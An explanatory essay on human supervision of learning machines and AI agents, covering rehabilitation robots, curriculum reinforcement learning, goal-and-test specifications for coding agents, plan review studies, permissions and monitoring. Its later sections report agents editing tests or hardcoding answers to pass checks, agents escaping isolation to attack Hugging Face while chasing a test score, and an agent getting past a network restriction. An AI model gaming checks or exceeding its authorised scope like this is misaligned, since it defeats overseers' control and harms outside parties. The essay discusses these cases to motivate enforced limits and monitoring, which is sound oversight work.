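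The evidence for robotic training is also better than the guideline suggests. A Cochrane review of 62 trials from the same year found that stroke patients who had robotic or similar machine-assisted training along with physiotherapy were more likely to walk independently. The benefit seemed greatest in the first three months after the stroke and for people who could not yet walk. The guideline concerned people at a later stage, who had usually regained some walking ability. A robot may therefore be most useful to patients who could otherwise hardly practise, and a therapist's finer adjustments may matter more later.

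To test the explanation properly, researchers would have to keep the robot, exercises and amount of practice the same and vary only the therapist's level of control. Hasson and colleagues cite no such comparison and list the effect of more therapist control among the open questions.

Low-level control has drawbacks too. Each patient needs one therapist's full attention, and a brief lapse could turn a helpful push into resistance. The robot would still spare the therapist physical strain, but it would save her little else. Hasson and colleagues are therefore interested in combining the therapist's control with the robot's. In one approach, the therapist first works with the patient through the handle, then steps back while the robot repeats what she did. In another, she could take the handle at any time and let go to return control to the algorithm.

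The argument from touch is weaker for an AI tutor that only exchanges text with pupils, because a teacher who reads a conversation afterwards has the same text the tutor had. That text leaves out the pupil's face and hesitations for both of them. As the therapist does, the teacher could take over one pupil's conversation for five minutes before setting that pupil's difficulty level for the week.

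## Setting the curriculum of a machine in training

The supervisors described so far mostly directed an operator that could already do the work. When a machine is still in training, its supervisor's choices also affect which skills it learns.

### Learning by trial and reward

In reinforcement learning, a machine tries actions, a program scores the results with a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy $\pi$ to make well-rewarded actions more likely. The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected total

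$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The simplest reward is 1 for success and 0 for everything else. It is easy to define, but an untrained machine rarely earns it. Suppose a robot must make ten correct moves in a row and has four options each time. Random moves succeed about once in a million attempts ($4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$), and until then the algorithm has almost nothing to learn from. If someone starts the robot three moves from the goal, it succeeds about once in 64 attempts. Once it has learned those three moves, it can start from six moves away.

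A curriculum is a sequence of tasks ordered by difficulty. Teachers and animal trainers have always used curricula, but according to *Learning to Play* (2026) they were long unpopular in AI because well-sorted tasks are hard to find.

A person can guide the training either by choosing the robot's tasks and goals, which are settings, or by correcting its actions while it works, which is live control. A correction has a longer effect in training than in the classroom because the algorithm also learns from it, as SPARC did from its teacher.

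### Raising and lowering the difficulty

In *Human Decision Makings on Curriculum Reinforcement Learning with Difficulty Adjustment*, Zeng, Duan and colleagues (2022) let people set the difficulty of simulated agents' training tasks. The user can intervene ten times in a training run, at the start of each tenth of the steps. Each time, she looks at how the agent is doing at the current level and makes the task easier, makes it harder or leaves it unchanged. The agent then trains at that level, without her controlling its movements, until her next decision.

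| Task | What the user adjusted | Training steps | Compared with training at full difficulty from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld: reach a square without hitting obstacles | Number of obstacles, up to 5 | 50,000 | Solved it with five obstacles; the other agent failed with more than three |
| Wall-Jumper: get over a wall, using a block if necessary | Height of the wall, up to 8 | 5 million | One user's agent did clearly better; another's ended about level |
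| SparseCrawler: crawl on four limbs to a moving target | Radius of the target's area, up to 40 | 10 million | Reached the target once or twice more per round |

Zeng and colleagues also tried an automatic curriculum that raised the wall in Wall-Jumper at fixed intervals. It did much worse than either user. For the first 3 million steps the walls were low enough to jump, and every step carried a small penalty, so fetching the block lowered the agent's score. By the time the walls were too high to clear without the block, the agent had learned to ignore it and couldn't adapt.

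The automatic curriculum wasn't adjusted to the agent's performance, so this result mainly supports adjusting difficulty in response to progress. It doesn't show that a person has to make the adjustment. Zeng and colleagues accept that someone could write a full set of if-then rules for these games, but expect human judgement to handle complicated real situations better. They tested few users, and the two Wall-Jumper runs suggest that a curriculum can depend a lot on who sets it.

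A supervisor can keep a robot's training tasks too easy for too long, but can also raise the difficulty too fast. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that if the difficulty rises too fast, the robot stops receiving useful signals. It also recommends keeping some earlier tasks in the training so that the robot does not forget them, and checking that the final tasks match the conditions it will work in.

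### Asking people which state is closer

A difficulty slider works only if someone knows what makes the task hard. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) presents HuGE, a method that gives people the easier task of saying which of two recorded states is closer to the goal. These are states the robot has passed through, such as the positions of its arm and the objects around it. People can answer whenever they like, and the robot does not wait for them.

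From these answers, the software estimates a distance $d$ to the goal for every recorded state. It chooses the distances to fit the answers, assuming that people pick state 1 over state 2 with probability

$$\frac{e^{-d_1}}{e^{-d_1} + e^{-d_2}}$$

It then picks a state for the robot to return to, with a probability proportional to $e^{-\alpha d}$, where $\alpha$ determines how strongly the choice depends on the estimates. With $\alpha = 1$ and three states at distances 1, 2 and 3, the robot returns to them 67, 24 and 9 per cent of the time. When the robot gets there, it moves randomly for a while and adds any new states to the record.

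The policy learns in a separate step that doesn't use the human answers. If the robot was aiming for a shelf and ended up at a door, the algorithm relabels the attempt as a successful trip to the door and trains the policy to repeat it. The policy gradually learns to reach all the places the robot has visited, which eventually include the goal.

This separation limits the damage from wrong answers. Suppose mistakes reverse the three estimates, so that the state nearest the goal gets a distance of 3. The robot then starts from that state 9 per cent of the time instead of 67, so it needs about seven times as many attempts to explore from there as often. If the algorithm used the estimates as a reward, the policy would learn to go to the wrong state and stay there, because leaving would lower its score, and further training would reinforce this behaviour.

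When Torne and colleagues added a lot of noise to the answers in simulations, learning took longer but still succeeded. That doesn't guarantee success within a practical time, and HuGE offers no protection if the supervisor chose the wrong goal or the machine meets the goal as stated but not as intended.

The method needs very little human time. In one experiment, 109 people in 13 countries gave 2,678 answers to guide a robot in a simulated kitchen. Giving 30 answers took less than two minutes on average, so all the answers together took under three hours. Starting from five demonstrations, a real robot learned to pick up and place objects from about 130 answers over 20 hours of training. At the same speed, those answers would take less than nine minutes. Asking questions more often helped the robot learn in fewer steps but required more answers in total, which can be worthwhile when robot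 time is expensive.

### Correcting the robot's movements

Live correction began as a way to fix a problem with imitation learning. A car trained to copy recorded human driving makes a small error, reaches a position that isn't in the recordings, and then makes a larger error. DAgger, an algorithm from 2011, lets the learner act and asks an expert what she would have done in each situation it reaches. The expert has to answer without full control of the car. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argued in *HG-DAgger* that this is less safe and also makes her answers worse, because the car doesn't respond to her steering as she expects. In their version, the human takes over completely when she thinks it necessary and then hands control back. This method did better than DAgger and plain imitation in simulated and real driving tests.

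A robot that only imitates struggles to become better than its teacher. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) therefore combined corrections with a reward for success. In their system, HIL-SERL, a person first gives 20 to 30 demonstrations, then watches the robot practise and takes over with a hand controller when it gets stuck or runs into trouble. The algorithm learns from the person's corrections and from the robot's own attempts.

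HIL-SERL reached 100 per cent success on every task, including inserting computer memory and assembling a car dashboard. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, though fitting a timing belt took 6. Imitation methods averaged 49.7 per cent, with the same number of attempts and corrections in most tasks. The robots trained with rewards were also faster, because the discount factor $\gamma$ makes an early success worth more. With $\gamma = 0.97$, success at step 54 is worth about four times as much as success at step 99.

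The corrections mattered a lot for some tasks. When the researchers replaced them with extra demonstrations, for a total of 200, success fell to 48 per cent for inserting memory and to zero for the dashboard. But the robot still succeeded every time at flipping an object in a pan. The researchers considered live correction impractical for whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, so they used only demonstrations. Live correction therefore seems to suit precise tasks that are slow enough for a person to follow and that the robot would rarely complete by chance.

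Later tests of HIL-SERL have been less favourable. In *ReF-HIL*, a different team (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran it on five tasks with 20 demonstrations each. Its success rates ranged from zero to 16.7 per cent, compared with 5 to 86.7 per cent for HG-DAgger and 91.7 to 100 per cent for the team's own method. The team's method reached 90 per cent within 18 to 63 minutes of training, so HIL-SERL might have caught up with more time. Researchers also tend to know their own method better than its rivals. Still, HIL-SERL's original perfect scores do not carry over to every robot and task.

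ReF-HIL also uses live corrections to limit the policy's actions. It learns which actions are close to what a human would do in each situation, and steers the policy back if it leaves that range. Within the range, the policy can look for better actions than the human's. In a cable-routing test, the researchers added a penalty for differing from the human-based reference action even within the range. After about 70 minutes, the robot succeeded 45 per cent of the time with the penalty and 90 per cent without it. They trained only one policy each way, so the size of the difference is uncertain. On a gear-assembly task, though, the robot did slightly better without the limit.

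### Reducing the human's time

Someone who corrects a robot gets tired and has to watch it even when she isn't touching the controls. *GAINS* (2026) notes that real corrections also often come late or contradict one another. Several recent methods therefore try to hand some of this work to software. Over five tasks, the software in *UniIntervene* (2026) cut the average human intervention rate to 14.6 per cent, compared with 34.3 per cent for HIL-SERL, and raised the success rate from 81 to 88 per cent. Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), keeps a human override as a safety measure. *Res-HIL* (2026) also generally needed a smaller share of human control than HIL-SERL, with similar final success.

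Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the live corrections with rules. Their system, AutoSERL, needs one recorded demonstration. If the robot's hand strays more than 2 centimetres from the relevant part of the recorded path, the software guides it to within 5 millimetres of a point further along. If the robot gets stuck near the object, the software moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. Once the robot completes the task with fewer than ten such interventions, the software stops intervening.

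AutoSERL reached a perfect score as fast as HIL-SERL or faster on five of six tasks. It learned to hang up a spoon in 35 minutes, compared with 70 for HIL-SERL, but took eight minutes to learn to insert a USB plug, compared with six. When the tolerance was reduced from 2 centimetres to 5 millimetres, the software interrupted so often that the robot explored too little, and when it was raised to 4 centimetres, the software gave too little help. When the researchers left the interventions on throughout training for the drawer-opening task, performance improved at first and then declined.

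This is a clear case of settings replacing live control, but the conditions were favourable. In these comparisons, the objects started in the same place each time, and every task involved one held object and one target. A person still had to mark each attempt as a success or failure. Liu, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that rules from a single demonstration would not cover tasks that can go wrong in many ways.

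| Method | What the person does | Human time during training | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty setting, Zeng and colleagues | Makes the task easier or harder | Ten decisions in a three-hour crawler run | Simulations with an obvious measure of difficulty |
| HuGE, Torne and colleagues | Compares pairs of states | About 130 answers in 20 hours | Long tasks where people can see progress |
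| HIL-SERL, Luo and colleagues | Watches and takes over | Usually one to two and a half hours of attention | Precise physical work at a manageable speed |
| AutoSERL | Gives one demonstration and marks successes | A judgement on each attempt | Simple tasks with predictable failures |

The table can't show which methods are better, because nobody has compared them all on the same tasks. HuGE's 20 hours are mostly robot time, while HIL-SERL's training is much shorter but needs a person throughout. A laboratory with one robot and a skilled supervisor might reasonably prefer HIL-SERL, and one with many simulated robots would have good reason to prefer a curriculum.

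A team can also combine the two. *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two people who supervise twelve robots. One walks among the robots, calls for help when a robot is about to fail, and sets a curriculum by hand, rearranging objects into situations where the current policy often fails. The other uses remote controls to demonstrate how to recover, a skill that can take weeks or months to learn. The trained robots succeeded in 80 to 95 per cent of attempts on four tasks. Setting a curriculum by rearranging objects is harder than setting one in simulation, where changing the height of a wall takes only a moment.

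### Who sets the curriculum now

Reinforcement learning also trains language models, for example on mathematics problems with answers that software can check. In a common method called GRPO, the model attempts each problem several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the average gap between an attempt's reward and $p$ is

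$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$$

This gap is largest, at 0.5, when the model solves half of its attempts. It falls to 0.18 at a success rate of 90 per cent and to zero when all attempts succeed or all fail. *Learning on the Job* (2025) uses this kind of reasoning to select training problems that are neither too easy nor too hard. A 50 per cent failure rate might discourage a pupil, but training a model does not have this drawback.

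Software now does much of the routine adjustment because it can measure success rates far more often than a person can. *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning* (2025) describes an algorithm that adjusts a target difficulty according to the model's rewards and picks the problems closest to that target. Zeng's users did this job by hand. People still set the boundaries in some systems. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) uses five bands of difficulty that researchers defined in advance, and assigns each problem to a band according to the model's current success rate on it.

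Human judgement also still shapes how difficulty is measured and the broad order of topics. *Disentangling Curriculum Learning in NLP* (2026) lists methods that rank examples by how long people took to label them or by which answers people preferred. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey of AI systems that search for and combine information, recommends four levels of tasks, from basic planning to work that combines text with images. It leaves open whether the agent could generate and select its own tasks during training.

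Some researchers have already trained models without human-written problems. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), one model both sets challenges and solves them, and the reported results match or exceed those of models trained on outside data. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) trained a small model on problems it had generated. In one setting, this produced 88 per cent of the improvement that a similar method achieved with human-written solutions. Both methods started with models already trained on large amounts of human text. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik and Dolev (2026) try to do without that text too. They call their work a proof of concept and say that people still largely select the data models train on.

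Language models now write training curricula for robots from a person's description of the task. *CRAFT* (2025) splits a request for two robot arms to lift a pot into approaching the pot, grasping it and lifting it together. The first curricula could be too simple, too long or unsuited to the final task, so the system has the language model merge several of them into a better one. *AURA* (2025) also produces a staged curriculum, for a humanoid robot, and revises the stages using the results of earlier training. *Adaptive Aerial Loco-Manipulation Policy Learning via LLM-Assisted Proactive Task Generation* (2026) uses a language model to generate new arm movements for a flying robot to practise against, based on the robot's recent performance.

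In most of this work, people still choose the final task and how to measure success, while software increasingly chooses the steps in between. But these research projects don't show how much of the curriculum people set for the largest commercial models.

A supervisor who leaves the order of tasks to software needs a separate way to check progress. If the software keeps adjusting the difficulty to hold the success rate near 50 per cent, that rate will look the same whether or not the machine is improving. She can set aside a fixed group of tasks at the final difficulty and test the machine on them regularly. In Wall-Jumper, regular tests on the highest walls would have revealed the problem while the agent was still doing well on the low ones.

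## Directing AI agents by goals and limits

A trained agent still needs instructions for each job. Programmers used to give these one message at a time, asking for a change, reading the result and asking for the next. Many now write down a goal, the tests the result must pass, what the agent may access or change, and when it must stop. The agent then works alone, sometimes for hours. People also give agents office tasks such as booking flights and paying bills, where it is often harder to test whether the result is good.

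### What the instruction contains

Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, calls such an instruction a loop specification, because the agent repeats a cycle of working and checking. It has five parts. A trigger, such as a person's command or a fixed time each night, starts the agent. The goal states the result, and a verification step checks whether the agent has reached it. A stopping rule ends the work. A memory, usually a set of files, holds the agent's notes, because the model doesn't retain information between runs. Permissions come mostly from the harness, the software that connects the model to files, tools and the internet.

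The stopping rule has to distinguish whether the agent succeeded, found nothing to do, met an obstacle, stopped making progress or used up its budget. Macedo insists that an error or an exhausted budget must never count as success. Miller's duty to report an impossible order serves the same purpose.

To see what people write in practice, Macedo sorted 50 loops from the Loop Library, a public catalogue, by the main check each one relied on.

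| Level | Main check on the agent's work | Loops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A fixed test with a definite result | 25 |
| 2 | A written rule, such as a required format | 10 |
| 3 | Real but slow results, such as customers' responses | 3 |
| 4 | Another model's opinion | 11 |
| 5 | A person's judgement | 1 |

Only one of the 50 loops relied mainly on a person to judge the work, but 18 (36 per cent) required human approval somewhere, mostly before actions that destroy something, spend money, or affect live systems or outsiders. These designers therefore use approval mainly to limit dangerous actions, and rely on tests to check the quality of the work. This fits the earlier advice to focus the supervisor's time on decisions that are hard to reverse.

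The catalogue shows how people design loops, but not how well the loops work. Macedo did the sorting alone, and the loops are not a random sample. The 36 per cent figure is also weak evidence about safety unless we know how many of the other 32 loops include a dangerous action. A person still starts 78 per cent of the loops by hand, so the agents are less independent than the slogans make them sound.

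### One task written two ways

Suppose a clinic wants its booking system to email patients the day before an appointment. Its programmer could give an agent step-by-step orders:

1. Open the file that holds the system's scheduled jobs.
2. Write a function that lists every appointment dated tomorrow.
3. Send the standard reminder to the patient for each one.
4. Run the function every day at 9 a.m.

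Or she could write a goal with tests and limits:

- **Goal:** Every patient with an appointment tomorrow gets one reminder today.
- **Tests:** An ordinary appointment produces one email. A cancelled appointment produces none. If the job runs twice by accident, the patient still gets only one.
- **Limits:** Work on a copy of the system that contains invented patients and cannot send real email. Change only the reminder code, and do not edit the tests.
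- **Stopping rule:** Stop when all the tests pass, after two hours, or after three attempts in a row without progress. Report which of these happened.

An agent that follows the orders will build exactly what they describe, including the programmer's mistakes. If the system keeps cancelled appointments in the same list as active ones, patients who cancelled will get reminders too. To prevent this with orders, the programmer would have to foresee the problem and work out the fix, whereas with a test she only has to foresee the problem and the agent finds the fix.

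| Fault | Step-by-step orders | Goal, tests and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who cancelled get a reminder | The orders miss it | The second test catches it |
| The job runs twice and sends two emails | The orders miss it | The third test catches it |
| The agent also rewrites the booking page | She sees it when she compares the changes with the orders | The limit prevents it, if software enforces it |
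| The subject line reveals the patient's condition | The standard text prevents it | No test catches it |
| The code works only for the invented patients | Unlikely, as there is no test to pass | The tests miss it |

The last two faults come from the agent's freedom in the second version. The programmer can rule out the subject-line fault with one more limit, once she has thought of it. To catch the last fault, she can hold back some tests with other patients and run them only when the agent has finished, as Macedo recommends. He also recommends proving that a test can fail, for example by removing the code that handles cancellations and checking that the second test then fails.

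Some faults will still pass every check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues studied how people find them. They gave participants programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken, and sometimes defective in a way that passed the automatic checks. When code visibly fails, a programmer knows where to start looking, but to find a silent defect she has to decide to look even though everything appears to work.

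The orders make review easier, because she can compare a short change with four instructions. They suit a small job whose solution she already knows. For a larger job, writing them takes almost as much effort as writing the code.

### Holland's plan, generate and implement workflow

Holland's *Structured Autonomy* prompts combine the two styles. The user describes a feature in a sentence or two, such as a page where people can edit their profile. A planning agent then researches the existing code and breaks the feature into steps. Each step will become a commit, a saved change that the user can undo separately. According to skills.sh's *structured-autonomy-plan*, the planning agent also marks unclear requirements and waits for the user's answers.

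A second agent turns the plan into complete code with a checklist for each step. A third agent, which runs on a cheaper model, puts the code in place, runs the tests and stops after each commit so that the user can try the result. The expensive models therefore handle only two requests.

The prompts leave the third agent almost no choices. *Structured Autonomy Workflow* (Holland, 2025) tells the second agent to include no "decide for yourself" moments and the third to write nothing outside the plan. By the definition used so far, the third agent is following a script. The autonomy is in the planning, where an agent turns a one-line request into a design. For the clinic, the planning agent would decide how the system records which reminders it has sent. The user should therefore read the plan most carefully, since the later agents will carry out any mistakes in it.

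Another gap is in the third agent's instructions, which require it to run the tests but do not specify what to do if one fails. The agent is not allowed to depart from the plan, so it cannot repair the code in its own way. An instruction to stop and report the failure would fix this.

Holland's later guide, on GitHub's blog, gives the working agent more freedom. It recommends letting the agent run any command inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do little damage. The user first asks for rough versions to compare and answers the agent's detailed questions about the plan. A feature called Autopilot then keeps the agent working until it has completed every item. The user reviews the result at the end, and a model from a different company looks for problems the agent missed.

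In the guide's example, the agent built a date picker and completed the plan, but some text was unreadable when the mouse passed over it, and the "Today" button did not return to the current day from the month or year view. Holland found these faults by using the date picker. He could have written a test for the button, but not for the overall design, which he also disliked.

GitHub's *Research, plan, and code with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) describes a similar pair of checks. The user can review a plan before the agent writes code, and the full set of changes before proposing to merge them. Software can also suggest the goal, while the developer still decides whether it is worth pursuing. In an example from GitHub's documentation, an automatic workflow examines a software component on Monday morning and recommends improvements. A developer asks for a plan that afternoon, an agent does two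 of the three resulting tasks, and the developer reviews them by Tuesday.

### Fixed rules and free implementation

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a team of three engineers at OpenAI, later seven, built an internal product in five months without writing any code by hand. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote about a million lines, including the tests and documentation, and the team merged roughly 1,500 sets of changes. Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand.

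The team made human review optional and had agents review most of the work because there was so much code to read. An average set of changes added nearly 700 lines, and the team merged 3.5 sets per engineer per day. To review them all, each engineer would have had to read more than 2,300 lines a day.

Lopopolo describes the approach as "enforcing invariants, not micromanaging implementations". An invariant is a rule that must hold in every version of the code. One rule requires the code to check the format of incoming data but leaves the method to the agent. Another divides each part of the product into layers and restricts which layers may depend on which. Programs called linters automatically check the code for breaches of these rules. The team wrote the linters' error messages to include repair instructions for the agent.

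At first the team put its guidance in one large file. The agent missed important rules, and the file soon went out of date. The team replaced it with about 100 lines that point to other documents. When a written rule was not enough, they turned it into software. The teachers in the study by Riahi and colleagues could not turn their rules into software, because the rules reached the chatbot only as text.

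The code still got worse in ways the rules did not cover. Codex copied existing patterns, including bad ones, and for a time the team spent every Friday cleaning up. The engineers then wrote down more principles and had agents regularly check for violations and propose fixes. Lopopolo says the team does not yet know whether a codebase written this way will stay coherent over years.

The account shows that a small team can build a working product this way, but it is weak evidence that others should. It comes from the company that sells the agent, and it includes no comparison team or defect count. A million lines is also a lot for a product with hundreds of users, so some of the code may be unnecessary. Lopopolo warns that the results depend on how the team built its tools and may not carry over to others without similar investment. He has since published twelve principles, and the property-software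 firm Orbital scored its own practice against them in *Grading Ourselves Against the Harness Engineering Playbook* (2026), which shows interest in the method more than success with it.

Linters check how agents wrote the code, but they cannot determine whether the product is useful. The engineers still judged that themselves. They set priorities, turned users' feedback into acceptance tests and checked the outcomes. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on Martin Fowler's website, similarly argues that a good harness need not eliminate human input but should direct it to where it matters most.

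### Trust in plausible plans

All these workflows rely on someone noticing when a plan is wrong. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people do this. Its 248 participants worked with an agent on six simulated tasks, such as paying a credit card bill, arranging a repair and planning a trip. The agent wrote a plan and turned each main step into one action. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

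Three of the six plans were correct and three had flaws. The researchers asked participants whether they trusted each plan to give a correct result. Among the 127 people who could not edit the plans, about 87 per cent trusted the correct ones and about the same share trusted the flawed ones, so their trust was almost useless for identifying the flawed plans.

The result is a little less damning than it looks, because a flawed plan did not always fail. The agent completed the credit card task correctly 78 per cent of the time unaided, so trusting that plan was reasonable. Clearer evidence comes from a currency task in which the user wanted to buy euros and sell dollars. The plan put both trades into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it never completed the task from the original plan. At least 80 per cent of participants who could not edit the plan still trusted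 it. The plan listed both trades, so to see the flaw, participants had to remember from the tutorial how the agent turned steps into actions.

Letting people edit the plans did not solve the problem. About one in nine people who could edit completed the currency task, but edits made the three correct plans slightly worse on average, and success at setting an alarm fell from about 92 to 79 per cent. Approving each action raised success on the trip task from about 5 to 23 per cent. The plan there was right, but the agent often chose an unsuitable itinerary. Over all six tasks, people who took part in both stages got 56 per cent right, compared with 54 per cent for the agent alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Taking part also made the work more demanding.

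The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model far weaker than those now in use, and participants could earn only an extra £0.05 for each high-quality plan and each correct result. Current models probably make fewer mistakes in such plans, but people may also check the plans less. The experiment can't show which effect is larger.

Programmers make a related mistake after the agent finishes. Several in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* treated the agent's plan as a record of what it had done, and judged the code by how good the plan looked. One admitted to not reading "every single thing it does". The agent may depart from its plan. For the clinic, the programmer should compare the plan with the files the agent changed, and test the reminders herself before any reach a patient.

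### Five roles for the user

The five roles in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* show how much the user has to do under these arrangements. The "operator" in this scheme is the user, not the agent.

| User's role | What the user does | An example from these workflows |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans and directs the work, with help on demand | The programmer who writes step-by-step orders |
| Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the agent, and can take over | Participants who edited plans and replaced actions |
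| Consultant | Gives feedback while the agent leads | Holland, answering questions about the date picker |
| Approver | Consents at risky or agreed points | The 18 loops that require human approval |
| Observer | Watches, and can stop the agent | A loop that runs to its stopping rule without approval |

The matches are approximate, because a user can have several roles in one job. Holland's user is a consultant while the agent plans, close to an observer while Autopilot runs, and a consultant again during the review. A designer should therefore choose a role for each stage. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design decision, so a developer can make even a very capable agent consult its user before every action.

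The human's role doesn't determine how much harm an agent can do. Two clinics could each have an observer overseeing an agent, but one agent might work on invented patients while the other is connected to live email. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes this difference using a separate term, agency, which depends partly on the tools an agent can use. Removing the email connection reduces the agent's agency without changing its autonomy.

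### Meeting a goal by forbidden means

The main objection to directing agents this way is that a goal doesn't determine the means. In the notation from the classroom example, the agent takes actions $a_1, a_2, \dots, a_T$ and leaves the system in a final situation $s_T$. If $G$ is the set of situations that pass the tests and $A$ the set of permitted actions, the specification requires

$$s_T \in G \quad \text{and} \quad a_t \in A \ \text{for every } t$$

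Many sequences of actions can satisfy both conditions, and the supervisor would reject some of them. In the delegation model, a cap worked because the tutor's choice was a single number. An agent's possible actions don't fall on a single scale, so the supervisor has to foresee which kinds of action would be bad.

The clinic's agent could pass the third test by deleting the record of the first email before the test counts the emails. It could also check its code on real patients' records if it found an old backup. The programmer never forbade either. Macedo lists similar cases in which agents edited a test instead of fixing the code, wrote the expected answer into the program, or tampered with the environment. He adds that instructions against this behaviour reduce it but don't eliminate it.

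This happened on a large scale in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test scored them. They were pursuing a good score in ways that no supervisor had authorised.

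In September, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The account gives less detail than METR's investigation, but it is relevant here because the reported failure concerned the limits of the work, not the quality of the results.

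The objection has limits. The agents in July were already attacking computers as part of their task, so an unauthorised attack was a smaller step for them than it would be for an agent that writes reminder emails. The two cases don't show how often ordinary coding or office agents exceed their limits, but they do show that a supervisor can't infer from a good result that the agent reached it by acceptable means.

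### Enforced limits and a check on actions

Defenders of goals and limits can reply that the supervisor should enforce the limits outside the model and have a person or program monitor the agent's actions. The clinic's programmer can store the tests where the agent can read them but not change them, and disconnect the copy from email. The agent's willingness to obey then matters less, just as a pilot's does when an Airbus computer limits a turn.

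An enforced limit can still fail. The agents in July were supposed to be isolated from one another. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent in training got past a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the training run and paused other work that let its most capable models use tools. Supervisors therefore need to test a barrier as they would test the agent, and should not connect anything behind it whose loss would be unacceptable.

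Narrower permissions reduce the damage when a barrier fails. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, suggests sorting actions by risk, so that harmless ones go ahead, risky ones need consent and some are never allowed. It also suggests that agents confirm the goal and scope before starting, and that developers be able to return to an earlier state if something goes wrong. The study offers these ideas as directions for future tests. Returning to an earlier state would restore the clinic's code, but it could not recall an email that had already been sent.

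Permissions can also grow with experience. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), Weber and Taneja propose separate permissions for each of an agent's skills. The agent starts by only observing, then produces drafts in isolation, then proposes work for approval, and finally acts alone under monitoring. To move up from the isolated drafts, it needs a falling rate of corrections. If a person corrects a share $\rho_t$ of its outputs in period $t$, two of the conditions are

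$$\rho_t < \rho_{t-3} \quad \text{and} \quad \rho_t \le \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold set in advance. Where the system has a reliable way to score quality, enough outputs must also score well. A person must then authorise the promotion. The system demotes the agent automatically if its work gets worse, without waiting for anyone.

A low correction rate can also mean that the reviewer has stopped reading. Suppose 12 per cent of the agent's outputs contain errors and the threshold is 5 per cent. A reviewer who catches every error reports a rate of 12 per cent. If she later catches only a third of them, the rate falls to 4 per cent, and the agent meets both conditions without improving. Weber and Taneja recommend planting known errors to check the reviewer. If she found 7 of 20 planted errors, the programmer could estimate the true error rate at $0.04 / 0.35$, or about 11 per cent, and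 refuse the promotion.

Weber and Taneja work for a company developing the system, and their small pilot used one model to score another's outputs. The pilot did not test whether promoting agents by these rules prevents harm.

Permissions for single actions also don't prevent harm that comes from combining actions. Suppose the clinic lets a later agent read the live system's error log and search the web for error messages. Each action is reasonable on its own, but if a line in the log contains a patient's name and the agent pastes the line into a search engine, it has disclosed that someone is a patient. To catch this, a monitor has to see both actions and connect them.

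*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents AgentMonBench, a benchmark for monitors of this kind. It tests whether a monitor can find important choices that an agent made during a long task but didn't show the user, such as an assumption about an incomplete requirement or a departure from instructions. The monitor also has to point to the evidence, because a user given only a warning would have to read the whole record to check it.

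With these additions, the supervisor still sets the goal and limits, and the agent still chooses its actions. But the supervisor can no longer judge the work by its result alone, and someone has to pay for the monitoring and respond to its warnings. The monitoring also has to be fast enough. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. The harness should hold irreversible actions until the check is complete. The clinic's system, for example, could hold the first day's reminders until the programmer has read a few.

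## Watching the work and keeping the power to stop it

A supervisor who has chosen the settings and left the operator to work still has to check whether the work is going well. She can look at the results, read a sample of sessions, respond to alerts, or follow trends over several weeks.

### Results, samples, alerts and trends

| Source | Example for the fractions tutor | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
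| Results | Scores on Friday's test | How the pupils got there, and harm the test doesn't measure |
| Samples | Full transcripts of a few sessions | Rare faults |
| Alerts | A message when a pupil mentions self-harm | Any problem nobody wrote an alert for |
| Trends | The share of exercises solved without hints, week by week | A fault that has been there since the first day |

The size of the sample determines which faults the teacher is likely to find. The calculation is the one for her test requests, with sessions in place of requests. If a share $p$ of sessions contains a certain fault, a random sample has a 95 per cent chance of including it at least once when the number of sessions $n$ satisfies

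$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

| Share of sessions with the fault | Sessions to read | Time at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1.5 hours |
| 5% | 59 | 3 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 15 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 150 hours |

A class of 30 with one lesson a day produces 150 sessions a week. A fault in 1 per cent of sessions would turn up once or twice a week, and the teacher would have to read nearly everything to find it. A developer with sessions from thousands of classes is much better placed to look for it. The table also assumes that the teacher recognises the fault whenever she reads a session that contains it. If she recognises it only half the time, she needs to read about twice as many sessions.

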